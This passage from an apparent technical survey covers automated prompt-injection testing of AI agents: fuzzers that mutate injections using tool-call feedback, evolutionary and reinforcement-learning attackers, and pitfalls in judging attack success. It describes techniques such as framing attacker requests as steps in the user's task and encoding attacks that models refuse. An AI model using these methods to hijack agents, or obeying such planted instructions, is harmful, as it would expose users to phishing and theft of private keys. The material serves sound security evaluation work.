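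Wang and colleagues tested the scheduling by replacing it with uniform random choice, and coverage grew much more slowly. But they removed the scoring and the selection rule together, so the improvement could come entirely from the scoring, with the UCB bonus adding nothing.

### Feedback from the agent's tool calls

GPTFUZZER, PROMPTFUZZ and AgentVigil are black-box fuzzers, which use only the outcome of each attempt. Developers testing their own agent can also use some information from inside the run, as grey-box fuzzers do. The grey-box fuzzer AFL records which code is executed, but that record would be of little use here because an agent's software loop is the same whatever the model does.

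*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records the sequence of tools that the agent calls. If an injection succeeds, the fuzzer saves it as a finding. If it fails but produces a sequence that no earlier run produced, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed. The fuzzer mutates the seed once for the new sequence, once more if two tools followed each other for the first time, and once more if the agent called a tool for the first time.

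In the Slack scenario, the agent should summarise an article and the attacker wants it to send Alice a phishing link. Suppose that in every earlier run the agent read the channel, opened the article and sent Alice a harmless summary. A new injection also fails, but the agent looks up the list of users before giving up. A black-box fuzzer would treat this like any other failure. VeriGrey would give the injection three mutations because the agent has at least started to do something unusual. This signal is noisy, however. The log includes each call's arguments as well as the tool's name, so by the paper's description a different search phrase could make a sequence count as new.

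The log also goes to the language model that writes the mutations, which uses it to guess why the last attempt failed. The model also receives the user's task and an instruction to present the attacker's request as a necessary step towards it. Zhang and colleagues call this context bridging. The technique assumes that the attacker can guess what the user will ask for, which is easier when the injection comes from a malicious code-scanning tool than from a random web page.

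Each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks had one campaign, with an average of 8.7 attacker goals to achieve in at most 100 agent runs. The table shows the share of goals achieved at least once.

| Target model (results from 2026) | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

AgentVigil's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a weaker baseline inspired by it. Their tool keeps every variant and mutates each seed once, with no scores or UCB rule. The table therefore doesn't show that feedback from tool calls beats AgentVigil's scheduler. Comparing models across rows is also risky, because each model wrote the injections used against itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have resisted injections better than GPT-4.1, or it may have written worse ones.

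In VeriGrey's ablation on GPT-4.1, removing feedback from tool calls lowered the share of goals achieved from 70.7% to 59.6%, while removing context bridging lowered it to 44.0%. How VeriGrey mutates an injection therefore mattered more than how it chooses one. Feedback helped most with the goals that AgentDojo rates as hard, where removing it halved the rate from 43.3% to 21.6%. These goals usually take several steps, so a failed attempt can still show that the agent got part of the way.

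For example, one goal in a campaign against Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, was to extract the user's private login keys. Two injections persuaded the agent to try. Both attempts failed for technical reasons, but each used a new shell command, and a later attempt succeeded. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten such goals, and the baseline achieved six.

Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can install skills, which are packages of code with written instructions for the agent. They took ten malicious skills from its public registry. In their original form, only one worked on each model. After up to 20 runs of mutation per skill, ten worked on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. This is strong evidence that replaying known attacks understates the risk, but the test didn't include a version without feedback, so the improvement can't be attributed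 to the scheduling.

### Tracing data to a dangerous action

A tester who has the source code of an agent's tools can choose targets before running anything. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) scans the tools for dangerous operations, such as running a shell command or a database query, and checks whether the tool's input can reach them. It then works backwards to find other tools that could supply this input, directly or through a saved file. One such chain searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to disk and executes it. Each step makes sense for a user who wants a software patch, but together they let code from a stranger's web page run on the user's machine.

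ChainFuzzer uses a language model to write a user request that should lead the agent through a chain of tool calls. A language model then compares the log of the run, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls, results and errors, with the intended chain to find where the agent departed from it. Another call edits that part of the request. ChainFuzzer keeps a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row, and only then plants the attack. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer splits up, encodes or reformats the attack.

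Wu and colleagues used ChainFuzzer to test 20 open-source agent applications running on GPT-5.1 and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them. Of these, 302 need more than one tool, so testing tools one at a time would miss most of them. However, 225 of the 365 require a malicious user, so they are not indirect prompt injection. The other 140 start from planted content, but they also depend on a user making the kind of request that ChainFuzzer wrote.

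Removing the search for chains reduced the total from 365 vulnerabilities to 63, exactly the number that involve a single tool. This mostly confirms that a fuzzer that doesn't search for chains won't find any. Without repairs to the user request the total was 96, and without mutation of the attack it was 132. None of these ablations tests scheduling, because ChainFuzzer works through a list of chains and has no UCB rule to remove.

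In a separate test, mutation raised the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 18.2% to 88.6%. This figure overstates the benefit of mutation because Wu and colleagues drew the test cases from vulnerabilities that the full fuzzer, which includes mutation, had already confirmed.

*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tests scheduling more directly, using a fuzzer whose seeds also target dangerous operations. The full campaign found 104 vulnerabilities, 75 with the initial seeds and 29 by mutating them. When the fuzzer selected seeds at random with the same budget, mutation found only 31% as many, or about 9. Choosing seeds by feedback therefore roughly tripled what mutation found but raised the total only from about 84 to 104. Replacing the tailored seeds with a generic template lowered the total much more, to about 46, and mutation didn't make up the loss.

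## Evolutionary search with a language model as mutator

A rule such as UCB picks the next seed, but the mutator that rewrites it often gets no record of what has already failed. Evolutionary search with a language model can supply that record by putting several earlier injections and their scores in the mutator's prompt. The model then selects what to build on and how to change it. It thus does much of the selection that the scheduling rule would otherwise do, and some campaigns need only a handful of new injections.

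An evolutionary algorithm keeps a set of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes new candidates from those that scored well. Its vocabulary comes from biology.

| Term | General meaning | In injection search |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The candidates that the algorithm currently keeps | The pool of injections tried so far, or the best of them |
| Fitness | The number that ranks candidates | The share of scenarios an injection breaks, or a judge model's grade |
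| Mutation | A change to one candidate | A language model rewrites one injection |
| Crossover | A mix of two candidates | A language model merges two injections |
| Selection | The rule for which candidates survive and reproduce | The fuzzer keeps the top scorers and shows them to the mutator |

The fuzzers in the previous section also loosely fit these definitions. In a textbook evolutionary algorithm, mutations are random and progress comes from selection over many generations. A language model can instead make deliberate changes, such as rewriting a blunt command as an extra line in the surrounding invoice.

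Selection can also fill the population with descendants of one early success. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues arranged GPTFUZZER's pool as a tree.

### MAP-Elites, from chatbots to agents

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015, counters this by making candidates compete only with similar ones. The tester chooses a few features that divide the candidates into a grid, and each cell keeps only its best candidate, the elite. If one feature is the technique, a false system notice that breaks 60% of scenarios replaces a weaker false notice but not a fictional frame that breaks 10%. The fictional frame survives and may become the parent of a better candidate.

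*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied the algorithm to chatbot jailbreaks, with a grid whose features include the kind of harm requested and the style of the attack. As the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it, each step samples an existing prompt from the grid and, separately, a target cell for the new prompt. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, the chatbot answers, and the new prompt replaces the cell's current elite if it does better. The rationale is that a prompt that works for criminal planning may need only small changes to work for hacking.

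The grid has to be defined before the search starts, so a kind of attack that nobody thought of has no cell of its own. The grid's size also limits how many prompts a campaign can return. *RainbowPlus* (2025) raises that limit by keeping several prompts per cell. It produced 10,418 unique prompts against one model, compared with 100 for the older method, but the additional prompts don't necessarily cover more kinds of attack.

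*T-MAP* (2026) applied the grid to agents with tools. Its attacks are direct requests from a malicious user rather than planted injections, but the search would work the same way for injections. The grid crosses eight risk categories with eight attack styles. A judge model grades each run on four levels: the agent refused, its tool calls ended in errors, it did part of the harm, or it did all of it. The mutator also receives an analysis of why the parent worked and why the current prompt in the chosen cell fell short, plus a record of which tool calls have tended to succeed after which others.

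Each method in the comparison could send 300 prompts per environment to an agent running on GPT-5-mini. The figures are averages over five environments, including Gmail and Slack.

| Method | Cells with a fully successful attack | Cells where the agent refused | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell, no search | 1.9% | 87.8% | 1.2 |
| Repeated fresh prompts | 10.0% | 63.1% | 6.0 |
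| Refining each cell's own prompt from its run | 15.6% | 50.3% | 9.2 |
| Adapting a good prompt from another cell | 32.5% | 23.1% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 12.5% | 21.8 |

Borrowing from another cell did twice as well as refining a cell's own prompt, even though the borrowing method had no analysis of the agent's runs. This supports the original idea that attacks carry over between categories. The absolute rates are less reliable because one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the prompts, analysed the failures and graded the results.

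### The genetic search of Nasr and colleagues

The best-known use of this method on planted injections is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues built several kinds of adaptive attack and broke most of the published defences they tested. For agents, they used a genetic search based on OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves text or code with a language model.

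The fuzzer keeps candidates in separate populations, called islands, and stores elites in a MAP-Elites grid. At each step it samples some elites and some random past attempts, and shows them to Gemini 2.5 Pro with their scores and the agent's responses. Gemini writes eight new injections, and the fuzzer runs the agent on each.

This grid sorts injections by length and diversity, not by technique. Two injections that use the same technique can therefore occupy different cells, so the grid keeps the texts varied but doesn't guarantee a variety of techniques.

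Nasr and colleagues found scoring the hardest part to design. The success checker's yes or no gives little guidance, so they used a second language model, the critic, to read the agent's response and grade each attempt from 1 to 10. An attempt might score a 3 if the agent mentions the planted request and declines it, and a 6 if the agent starts to carry it out and then stops.

The evaluation covered 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with at most 800 attempts each. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, the search broke every scenario, with a median of 13 attempts. Each step tries eight injections, so the median scenario broke in the second step, when the injections had gone through little evolution. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search broke 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 attempts among those it broke. AgentDojo's standard fixed injection never worked on that model.

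The choice of evolutionary algorithm may not matter much. A simpler version with one population and no grid did somewhat worse in a few settings, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the difference is large. Most campaigns stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. Results varied a lot between runs of the same search, so several short campaigns from different starting points would probably find more than a single long campaign would.

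### AutoDojo's leaderboard and diagnosis

AutoDojo is a much smaller search. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who can plant text in one place, has one goal, and can see only how often the attack succeeds. For example, an attacker who plants a false bill to redirect payments can count the payments that arrive, but never sees the agent's reasoning or learns which defence it uses.

Suppose eight different user requests all lead the agent to read the same bill. The fuzzer starts with seed injections from AgentDojo's fixed attack and two published attack tools. It tries them on all eight requests and ranks the injections on a leaderboard by number of successes. Each iteration then has three steps.

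In the diagnosis step, an optimiser model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) reads the top five injections with their scores, the document around the injection, and general descriptions of the kinds of defence. It separates the injections that worked at least once from those that never did, proposes an explanation for the difference, and recommends what to try. It can change one element of the best injection, combine two that partly work, or rewrite one to match the style of the document. It may start afresh with an untried strategy only when everything has failed.

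In the generation step, the model follows one recommendation to write one new injection. The prompt lists values, such as account numbers, that must appear unchanged, which prevents some of the lost goals described earlier. It also includes a short history of recent moves, and the model must switch strategies if the current one has stalled.

The fuzzer then tests the new injection by running the agent on all eight requests, and adds the injection to the leaderboard. After six iterations, it returns the best injection that the optimiser wrote. In this example, the search would take 48 agent runs and 12 calls to the optimiser, plus the runs used to score the seeds.

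The fuzzer is not allowed to return a seed, even if the seed was better than the mutations. This rule isolates what the search adds, but it understates what an attacker could do. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, AutoDojo's injections succeeded in 52.4% of cases, while AgentDojo's fixed injection, which a real attacker would have kept, succeeded in 58.6%.

Ma and colleagues tested how much the design matters on the same model protected by PIGuard, a filter that removes sentences resembling instructions. The default design succeeded in 28.0% of 389 cases.

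| Change to the default | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Two iterations instead of six | 26.0% |
| Twelve iterations | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the optimiser | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the optimiser | 24.9% |
| Reasons for each failure and the filter's scores added | 23.4% |

Each figure comes from one run, and the gap between six and twelve iterations is about 11 cases, so none of these differences is very reliable. Still, the search achieves most of its result within two iterations, so most of that result seems to come from the seeds and the optimiser's general knowledge of attacks, with a modest contribution from the feedback.

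The optimiser did worse when given the reason each injection failed, although feedback from tool calls had helped in VeriGrey. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower result to the optimiser concentrating on getting past the filter, which produced injections that reached the agent but no longer persuaded it. A search with two obstacles can get better at overcoming one by getting worse at the other, so a tester who adds feedback should check that the score still reflects both.

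### Reliable injections and lucky ones

Counting an injection's successes over several requests also makes the search less likely to favor weak injections that worked by chance. Suppose a campaign produces 20 weak injections that each work 10% of the time and one strong injection that works 60% of the time. If the fuzzer runs each injection once, the weak ones will produce two successes on average and the strong one 0.6. About three in four successes would then come from weak injections, and the fuzzer would spend its next steps mutating them.

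Now suppose that the fuzzer runs each injection on eight requests and treats at least four successes as promising. If the runs are independent, the strong injection passes with probability

$$\sum_{j=4}^{8}\binom{8}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,8-j}\approx 0.83.$$

The same calculation with 0.1 and 0.9 gives each weak injection a probability of about 0.005 of looking promising. The 20 weak ones should together produce only 0.1 false leads on average, so nearly nine in ten promising injections would be strong. This takes eight times as many runs per injection, but it keeps the search from building on injections that succeeded by chance.

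Because the eight requests differ, an injection that scores two out of eight might work a quarter of the time on every request, or always on two requests and never on the others. Selecting by this count favours injections that work on many requests, which suits an attacker who has to plant one text and wait for whoever reads it. It can also discard a text that works perfectly on only one request, which would suit an attacker who knows the user's request. When Ma and colleagues ran the optimiser on each request separately, the success rate in the travel suite rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

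### A fitness that also penalises refusal

If fitness counts only successful attacks, an agent that refuses everything looks perfectly secure. Pai, Shah and Patel (2026), in *NAAMSE*, avoid this by also searching for ordinary requests that the agent refuses. Their pool holds over 128,000 adversarial prompts and 50,000 ordinary requests. Judge models score each response from 0 to 100, giving high scores to harmful compliance with adversarial prompts and to refusals of ordinary requests.

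Two dummy agents served as a check on the score, where lower is better. One that always refused scored 4.5 on the adversarial prompts but 79.9 on the ordinary ones. One that always complied scored 69.1 on the adversarial prompts and 7.7 on the ordinary ones. Reports should keep the two scores separate, because averaging them would make these very different agents look about equally bad.

The score also determines the next step. Below 50, the search drops the prompt and samples a different part of the pool. Between 50 and 80, it looks for similar prompts. From 80 up to 100, it applies a stronger mutation, such as a role-play frame or an encoding. At 100, it stops pursuing that kind of attack and moves elsewhere, which is a crude but sensible way to avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly.

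In a ten-step test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full search averaged a score of 79.8, compared with 54.8 for mutation alone and 42.9 for exploration alone. Pai and colleagues conclude that mutation alone gets stuck. The test doesn't establish this, because each version was run only once and the mutation-only run started from a lower score (47 against 80). That run also reached 80 at the third step and then fell back to 53, so keeping the best prompt so far might have solved part of the problem.

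NAAMSE sends its adversarial prompts directly to the agent, which should refuse them. An agent that finds an injection in an email should ignore it and finish the user's task, so a version of NAAMSE for injections would penalise the agent for abandoning that task. *Learning to Inject* (2026) also measures whether the user's task succeeds, but it rewards the attacker for that success as well as for achieving its own goal, which makes the attack harder to notice.

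### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The searches described so far start over for each new scenario or entry point. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker model. In RL-Hammer (2025) and PISmith (2026), the attacker model writes a group of injections for one goal, and the trainer runs the target on each. An injection earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to make injections that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. After many rounds over many scenarios, the attacker can write a strong injection on the first try.

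A genetic search therefore needs new agent runs for every scenario. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues with 31 generations of eight injections, or 248 agent runs per scenario. At that rate, the 560 scenarios of AgentDyn, a newer benchmark than AgentDojo, would need about 139,000 runs. A trained attacker needs training only once and can then write injections for all 560 scenarios with little further computation. Developers who want thousands of successful injections to train a more robust agent therefore tend to use reinforcement learning, while a genetic search suits a hard test of a few dozen scenarios.

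Training only works if some injections succeed. For a group of $K$ injections that each succeed with probability $s$, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

A group provides no training signal when all its rewards are equal, because each reward then equals the group average. With $K=16$, about 56% of groups are useful if the attacker succeeds on 5% of attempts, but only about one group in 600 is useful if it succeeds on one attempt in 10,000.

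Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. RL-Hammer and PISmith, Yin's earlier method, both scored zero after training directly against these models. They solved the problem by training one small, four-billion-parameter attacker model on a sequence of increasingly robust targets. Before each stage, they froze the attacker and checked that it could already break the next target at least occasionally.

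| Targets used in training, in order | ASR@10 against GPT-5.6-Luna | ASR@10 against GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The final target only (PISmith or RL-Hammer) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | – | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Ordering the targets from weak to strong isn't enough, since GPT-4o-mini was nearly useless as the first target. It may have been so easy to attack that crude injections earned full reward. The attacker trained on only one of AgentDyn's three suites but succeeded against Terra in 32% and 45% of scenarios in the other two, so what it learned applied beyond the training tasks. Without more training, it also reached an ASR@10 of 47.3% against GPT-6-Luna, a newer model.

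Whether search or training works better depends on the budget and the target. Ma and colleagues gave RL-Hammer, PISmith and AgentVigil the same number of agent runs as AutoDojo's six iterations. None had a success rate above 23.1% against the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, less than half AutoDojo's rate. The two trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, improved with their full published training, but AutoDojo stayed ahead in most settings. The comparison also favours AutoDojo because its optimiser is a large commercial model, while the trained attackers have only four or eight billion parameters.

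Damianakis and Psounis compared attackers given equal compute. Against Qwen3.6-35B, the attacker from Climbing the Hill had the highest success rate on AgentDojo, ahead of their own untrained search. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model they tested, their search did better than both Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo. An attempt with their search took 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for the other attackers once training was included. A tester checking a single model may therefore get more from many quick attempts, and training becomes more worthwhile as the number of scenarios grows.

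### What goes wrong in both

Both methods tend to settle on one trick because they reward a repeated success as much as a new one. A bonus for varied text doesn't fix this. He et al. note that RL-Hammer's attacker earned such a bonus by changing capitalisation and adding irrelevant sentences while keeping the same strategy. Their method, PIPETTE, gives the bonus only to successful injections whose strategy a language model cannot explain from those already found. This is closer to what a tester wants, although it relies on the model recognising an old strategy in new words.

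Search also stalls when every candidate fails, though less completely than training does. Selection can't rank candidates that all score zero, but the optimiser can still try ideas from its general knowledge. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's workspace suite partly for this reason, since their agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases. The remedies all create smaller steps towards success, through a critic's grades, better seeds or an easier starting target. A search with a flat score may still succeed. In one of Nasr and colleagues' training runs, the score stayed low until the attacker found a few injections that partly worked, then rose quickly.

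The opposite problem is a score that rises while the attacks get no better. Nasr and colleagues scored one of their trained attackers by how likely the target was to produce a certain phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which makes a language model likely to echo it but is little evidence of whether the defence works. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

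Even a small judging error rate becomes serious in a long search. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, 800 failures will produce about eight false successes, and the chance of none is $0.99^{800}\approx 0.0003$. Almost every scenario would then appear broken, even for an agent that resisted every attempt. An evolutionary search makes this worse by using the false successes as parents, so later injections inherit whatever fooled the judge. Rerunning the winning injections with a different success checker that was not used in the search would catch many of these errors.

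## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A success checker can accept an attempt that failed (a false positive) or reject one that succeeded (a false negative). False positives accumulate along with real successes over a long search, so a tester needs to know how each kind of checker errs.

### Programs that inspect the outcome

A program that inspects the environment after the run, like AgentDojo's, is usually the most reliable checker. But it tests only the conditions its programmer specified, which can differ from what the user or the attacker wanted.

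In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found a faulty check in AgentDojo's Slack suite. For a task like the summary for Alice, the check required the recipient's inbox to hold exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sent a good summary and then a second message failed. An agent that also obeys an injection may well send a second message. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed such checks and moved injections that had overwritten information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

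Other checkers inspect the agent's tool calls, so the tester has to decide how closely the arguments must match. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict measure, which requires the agent to carry out the attacker's goal with the right arguments, and a relaxed one, which also counts attempts with wrong or missing arguments. The strict measure is better for assessing harm, since an agent that emails a file to a mistyped address hasn't helped the attacker. The relaxed measure is better for assessing whether the agent obeys injections, because the injection still hijacked that agent, and the next variant may lead it to use the right address.

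A tool-call check also works only if the agent chose the tool. Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection at each step and counted any call to them as a success. Bhagwatkar and colleagues instead let GPT-4o choose from the full list, which still contained those tools. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, so most of the original figure came from the benchmark's design.

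### Judge models

Judging whether some attacks succeeded requires reading the agent's reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which attackers had to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out. A program checked the harmful tool call, and a judge model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. Every score had to exceed 7 for an attack to succeed. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks.

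The second check greatly lowers the measured success rate. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, but only about 53% of those passed the judge, which gives the published ASR of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 24% of the harmful actions passed. A low ASR in this competition can therefore mean that the agent resisted or that it obeyed and then told the user. Dziemian and colleagues based the threshold of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data, so both the harmful-action rate and the ASR are worth reporting.

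Judge models can be much less accurate on attack outputs than their usual validation suggests. *AdversaBench* (2026) points out that the often-quoted figure of over 80% agreement with people comes from choosing the better of two answers, not from passing or failing a single one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 chatbot responses to jailbreaks, all of which one automatic judge had marked as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). On a balanced subset, four other judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip. Changing their thresholds didn't help. Combining them didn't help either, because they often gave the same wrong answer.

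These cases were hard because one judge had already called each of them "harmful", and the four judges would probably do better on an ordinary mix. But a search also leaves the tester with cases that a judge has already flagged. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is also a vaguer question than whether an agent paid a certain account.

Judges also make mistakes on plain facts. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fill in web forms and graded some of its attack-free runs with both a judge model and a strict program. The judge accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the runs that failed the program's check, and rejected none that passed it. In training, it accepted two forms with totals of 10,102 and 8,862 where the right answer was 21,042. The attacker in this study wants the user's task to fail, so a lenient judge undercounts successful attacks. The same judge would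 overcount them if it were grading whether the attacker's goal was met.

A sensible compromise is to let a program decide whether an attack succeeded and have a language model help. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if fixed rules confirm the harmful consequence and the record of the run connects it to the injected text. The language model extracts evidence from complicated runs and explains where failed ones stopped, but it can't confirm a finding alone.

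### Rare successes among thousands of attempts

Suppose a campaign makes 10,000 attempts on a robust agent, and 0.1% of them truly succeed. The checker catches every real success but also accepts 0.5% of the failures. The expected counts are

$$10{,}000\times 0.001=10\ \text{real successes},\qquad 9{,}990\times 0.005\approx 50\ \text{false ones}.$$

The tester sees about 60 successes, of which only 10 are real, and reports an ASR of 0.6% instead of 0.1%. If attacks on another agent truly succeeded 20% of the time, the same checker would report 2,000 real successes and 40 false ones, an error too small to notice. The checker therefore has to be more accurate for agents that resist more attacks.

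Subtracting the errors afterwards is harder than it looks. If the checker accepts a share $A$ of all attempts and a share $f$ of the failures, the true rate is

$$\pi=\frac{A-f}{1-f}.$$

With $A=0.6\%$ and $f=0.5\%$, this gives 0.1%. But if the tester estimates $f$ at 0.4%, the result doubles to 0.2%. Examining the 60 reported successes is much easier than measuring $f$ that precisely.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that people confirm. In one comparison, this correction moved the Best-of-N attack from first place to last. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 random variations of each request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful, so it has many chances to find a response that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several accepted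 responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Re-execution removes many false successes with few extra runs. Replaying each of the 60 reported injections five times takes 300 runs, or 3% of the number in the original campaign. Suppose the real injections work half the time and the checker's errors are random. If the tester keeps only injections that succeed at least twice in five replays, this will retain about eight of the ten real ones and almost certainly remove all 50 false ones.

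The errors may not be random, though. A wording that fools a judge once may fool it every time, so a person or a different checker should read the surviving runs. Some of the rejected runs need reading too. If only one in a thousand rejected runs was really a success, a random sample of 100 would probably contain none, so it is more useful to read the runs that failed the strict check even though the agent called the attacker's tool.

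Some attempts can't be scored fairly, for example because the connection dropped. Damianakis and Psounis count these against the attack's budget but don't show them to the attacker model as failures. A tester should report the number of these attempts, because a crashed run isn't evidence that the agent resisted the attack.

### Whether the test case was valid

Even a checker that works perfectly gives a meaningless result if a mutation has made the test invalid. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay an invoice from A. A note in the invoice with instructions to pay B is an attack. But if a mutator instead changes the trusted record so that the invoice names B, an agent that pays B is completing the task correctly.

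In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) ran four small open models on 64 tasks with hostile notes, harmless edits and deliberate changes to the task, then scored the same stored runs under different rules for which edits count as valid tests. One common rule accepts any edit that keeps the text's embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, close to the original's. Under one version of this rule, Mistral-7B appeared vulnerable on all 64 tasks, but only 26 had a successful attack that left the task intact. The other 38 counted solely because of edits that changed the task, such as replacing the payee. The rule fails because replacing one name changes the embedding less than adding a whole hostile note does.

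Shahriyar and colleagues therefore check each case before the agent runs. A program confirms that the edit is in a permitted place, that the payee, amount and other defining facts are unchanged, and that the agent can still complete the task. They separately record whether the injected text appeared in what the agent read, because an agent that never opens the poisoned article hasn't resisted the attack.

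The attackers in AdvSim2Real could choose whether and when to inject. After training, the agent's task completion rate was still 23.85 percentage points lower under attack than without one. When Hashmi and colleagues counted only the runs in which the attacker requested an injection, the gap was 31.88 points. The larger gap may partly reflect which runs the attackers chose to target.

### Attack-free runs and noise

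An attack-free run repeats the same user task with the injection removed and applies the same checks. If the success checker still reports that the attacker's goal was achieved, either the checker is wrong or the agent does the harmful thing unprompted. These runs give an estimate of $f$, but it may be too low. When an agent quotes an injection while refusing it, a judge can wrongly count the attack as successful, and this error can't occur in a run with no injection. Attack-free runs also show whether the agent can do the user's task at all. Shahriyar and colleagues added a check for tasks that pass when the agent does nothing, since passing one of those doesn't show that the agent is capable.

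Clean runs also show how much results vary by chance. Hashmi and colleagues paired 9,449 attacked runs with clean runs of the same agent on the same task with the same random seed. Their judge assessed whether the agent completed the user's task.

| | Attacked run completed the task | Attacked run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run completed the task | 48.9% | 29.1% |
| Clean run failed | 5.5% | 16.6% |

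The injection probably did not cause all of the failures in the 29.1%. In 5.5% of pairs, the agent failed without an attack and succeeded with one, and an injection meant to stop the agent is unlikely to have helped it. Hashmi and colleagues treat the 5.5% as a measure of noise between runs. Two runs of the same task without an attack would be equally likely to differ in either direction, so chance should also turn some successes into failures. Subtracting 5.5 from 29.1 leaves 23.6 points, which is the drop in the overall completion rate. The noise is probably larger than 5.5%, since the attacks would have prevented some successes that would otherwise have happened by chance.

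In 13.4% of the pairs that went from success to failure, the agent took the same actions both times and only its final message differed. The judge's verdict changed with the agent's report of what it did.

These numbers come from a small model in simulated web pages, so they don't carry over directly to other agents. This kind of noise matters most when the attacker only wants the task to fail, because an agent will hardly ever send Alice a particular phishing link by accident.

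### The highest achievable success rate

An attacker can't make an agent do something it is unable to do. AgentDojo's own check for this gives the agent the attacker's task directly. Damianakis and Psounis did the same with Qwen3.6-35B, repeating each task 50 times. The share of scenarios in which the model completed the task at least once is a cap on ASR. They note that most evaluations report no such cap, so readers assume it is 100%. If the cap were 75%, an ASR of 60% would mean that the attacks had succeeded in four-fifths of the scenarios where success was possible.

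Damianakis and Psounis rightly call the cap a heuristic. An agent that completes a task in 1% of direct runs will fail all 50 about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$), yet a campaign of several hundred attempts might succeed. The agent may also refuse a user's request, such as copying out private keys, but carry it out when an injection presents it as a routine step. A tester should therefore read the failed direct runs and separate those in which the agent refused from those in which it was unable to complete the task. Inability lowers the ASR, but that protection may disappear when the developer upgrades the model.

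### Replaying the best injection

A fuzzer usually reports its best injection with the same score it used to select it. That score is too high on average, even if the checker makes no mistakes, because the search favours injections whose scores were raised by luck.

Suppose that every injection in a campaign works 20% of the time, and the fuzzer tests each one on eight independent runs. The average score of the winner depends on how many injections compete:

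| Injections tested | True success rate of each | Average score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 39% |
| 20 | 20% | 49% |
| 100 | 20% | 60% |

This bias can affect even AutoDojo's short search of six new injections. It is smaller when one injection is truly much better than the rest or when each injection is run more times.

Single successes are an extreme case because an injection tested once scores either 0% or 100%. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them, including on the models they had originally broken. Many failed. The Claude and GPT models were among the hardest to attack, but half or more of the attacks that had originally broken each of these models worked on it again. This was about the same as the repeat rate on weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

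The remedy is to choose the injection first, then replay it in fresh runs and report only the results of those runs. When Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoDojo, they made up to 99 attempts per entry point, then ran five replays per scenario. Five replays expose most injections that succeeded by luck, but they give only a rough success rate. A tester who replays the top ten injections and reports the best replay score reintroduces the same bias. If the claim is that the injection works on requests in general, the fresh runs should also use new user requests.

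Selection doesn't invalidate ASR@k in the same way. One confirmed success shows that an attacker can break a scenario, even if the injection fails on every replay. The replays instead measure how likely the injection is to work for an attacker who plants it once.

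## Counting distinct weaknesses and estimating the unfound ones

A campaign against a weak agent can produce thousands of confirmed successes that all exploit the same weakness. Miller and colleagues could group crashes by the programming mistake behind them, but an agent has no faulty line of code to find. The tester has to group the successes by looking at the injections and at what the agent did, and the number of distinct weaknesses depends heavily on how the tester groups them.

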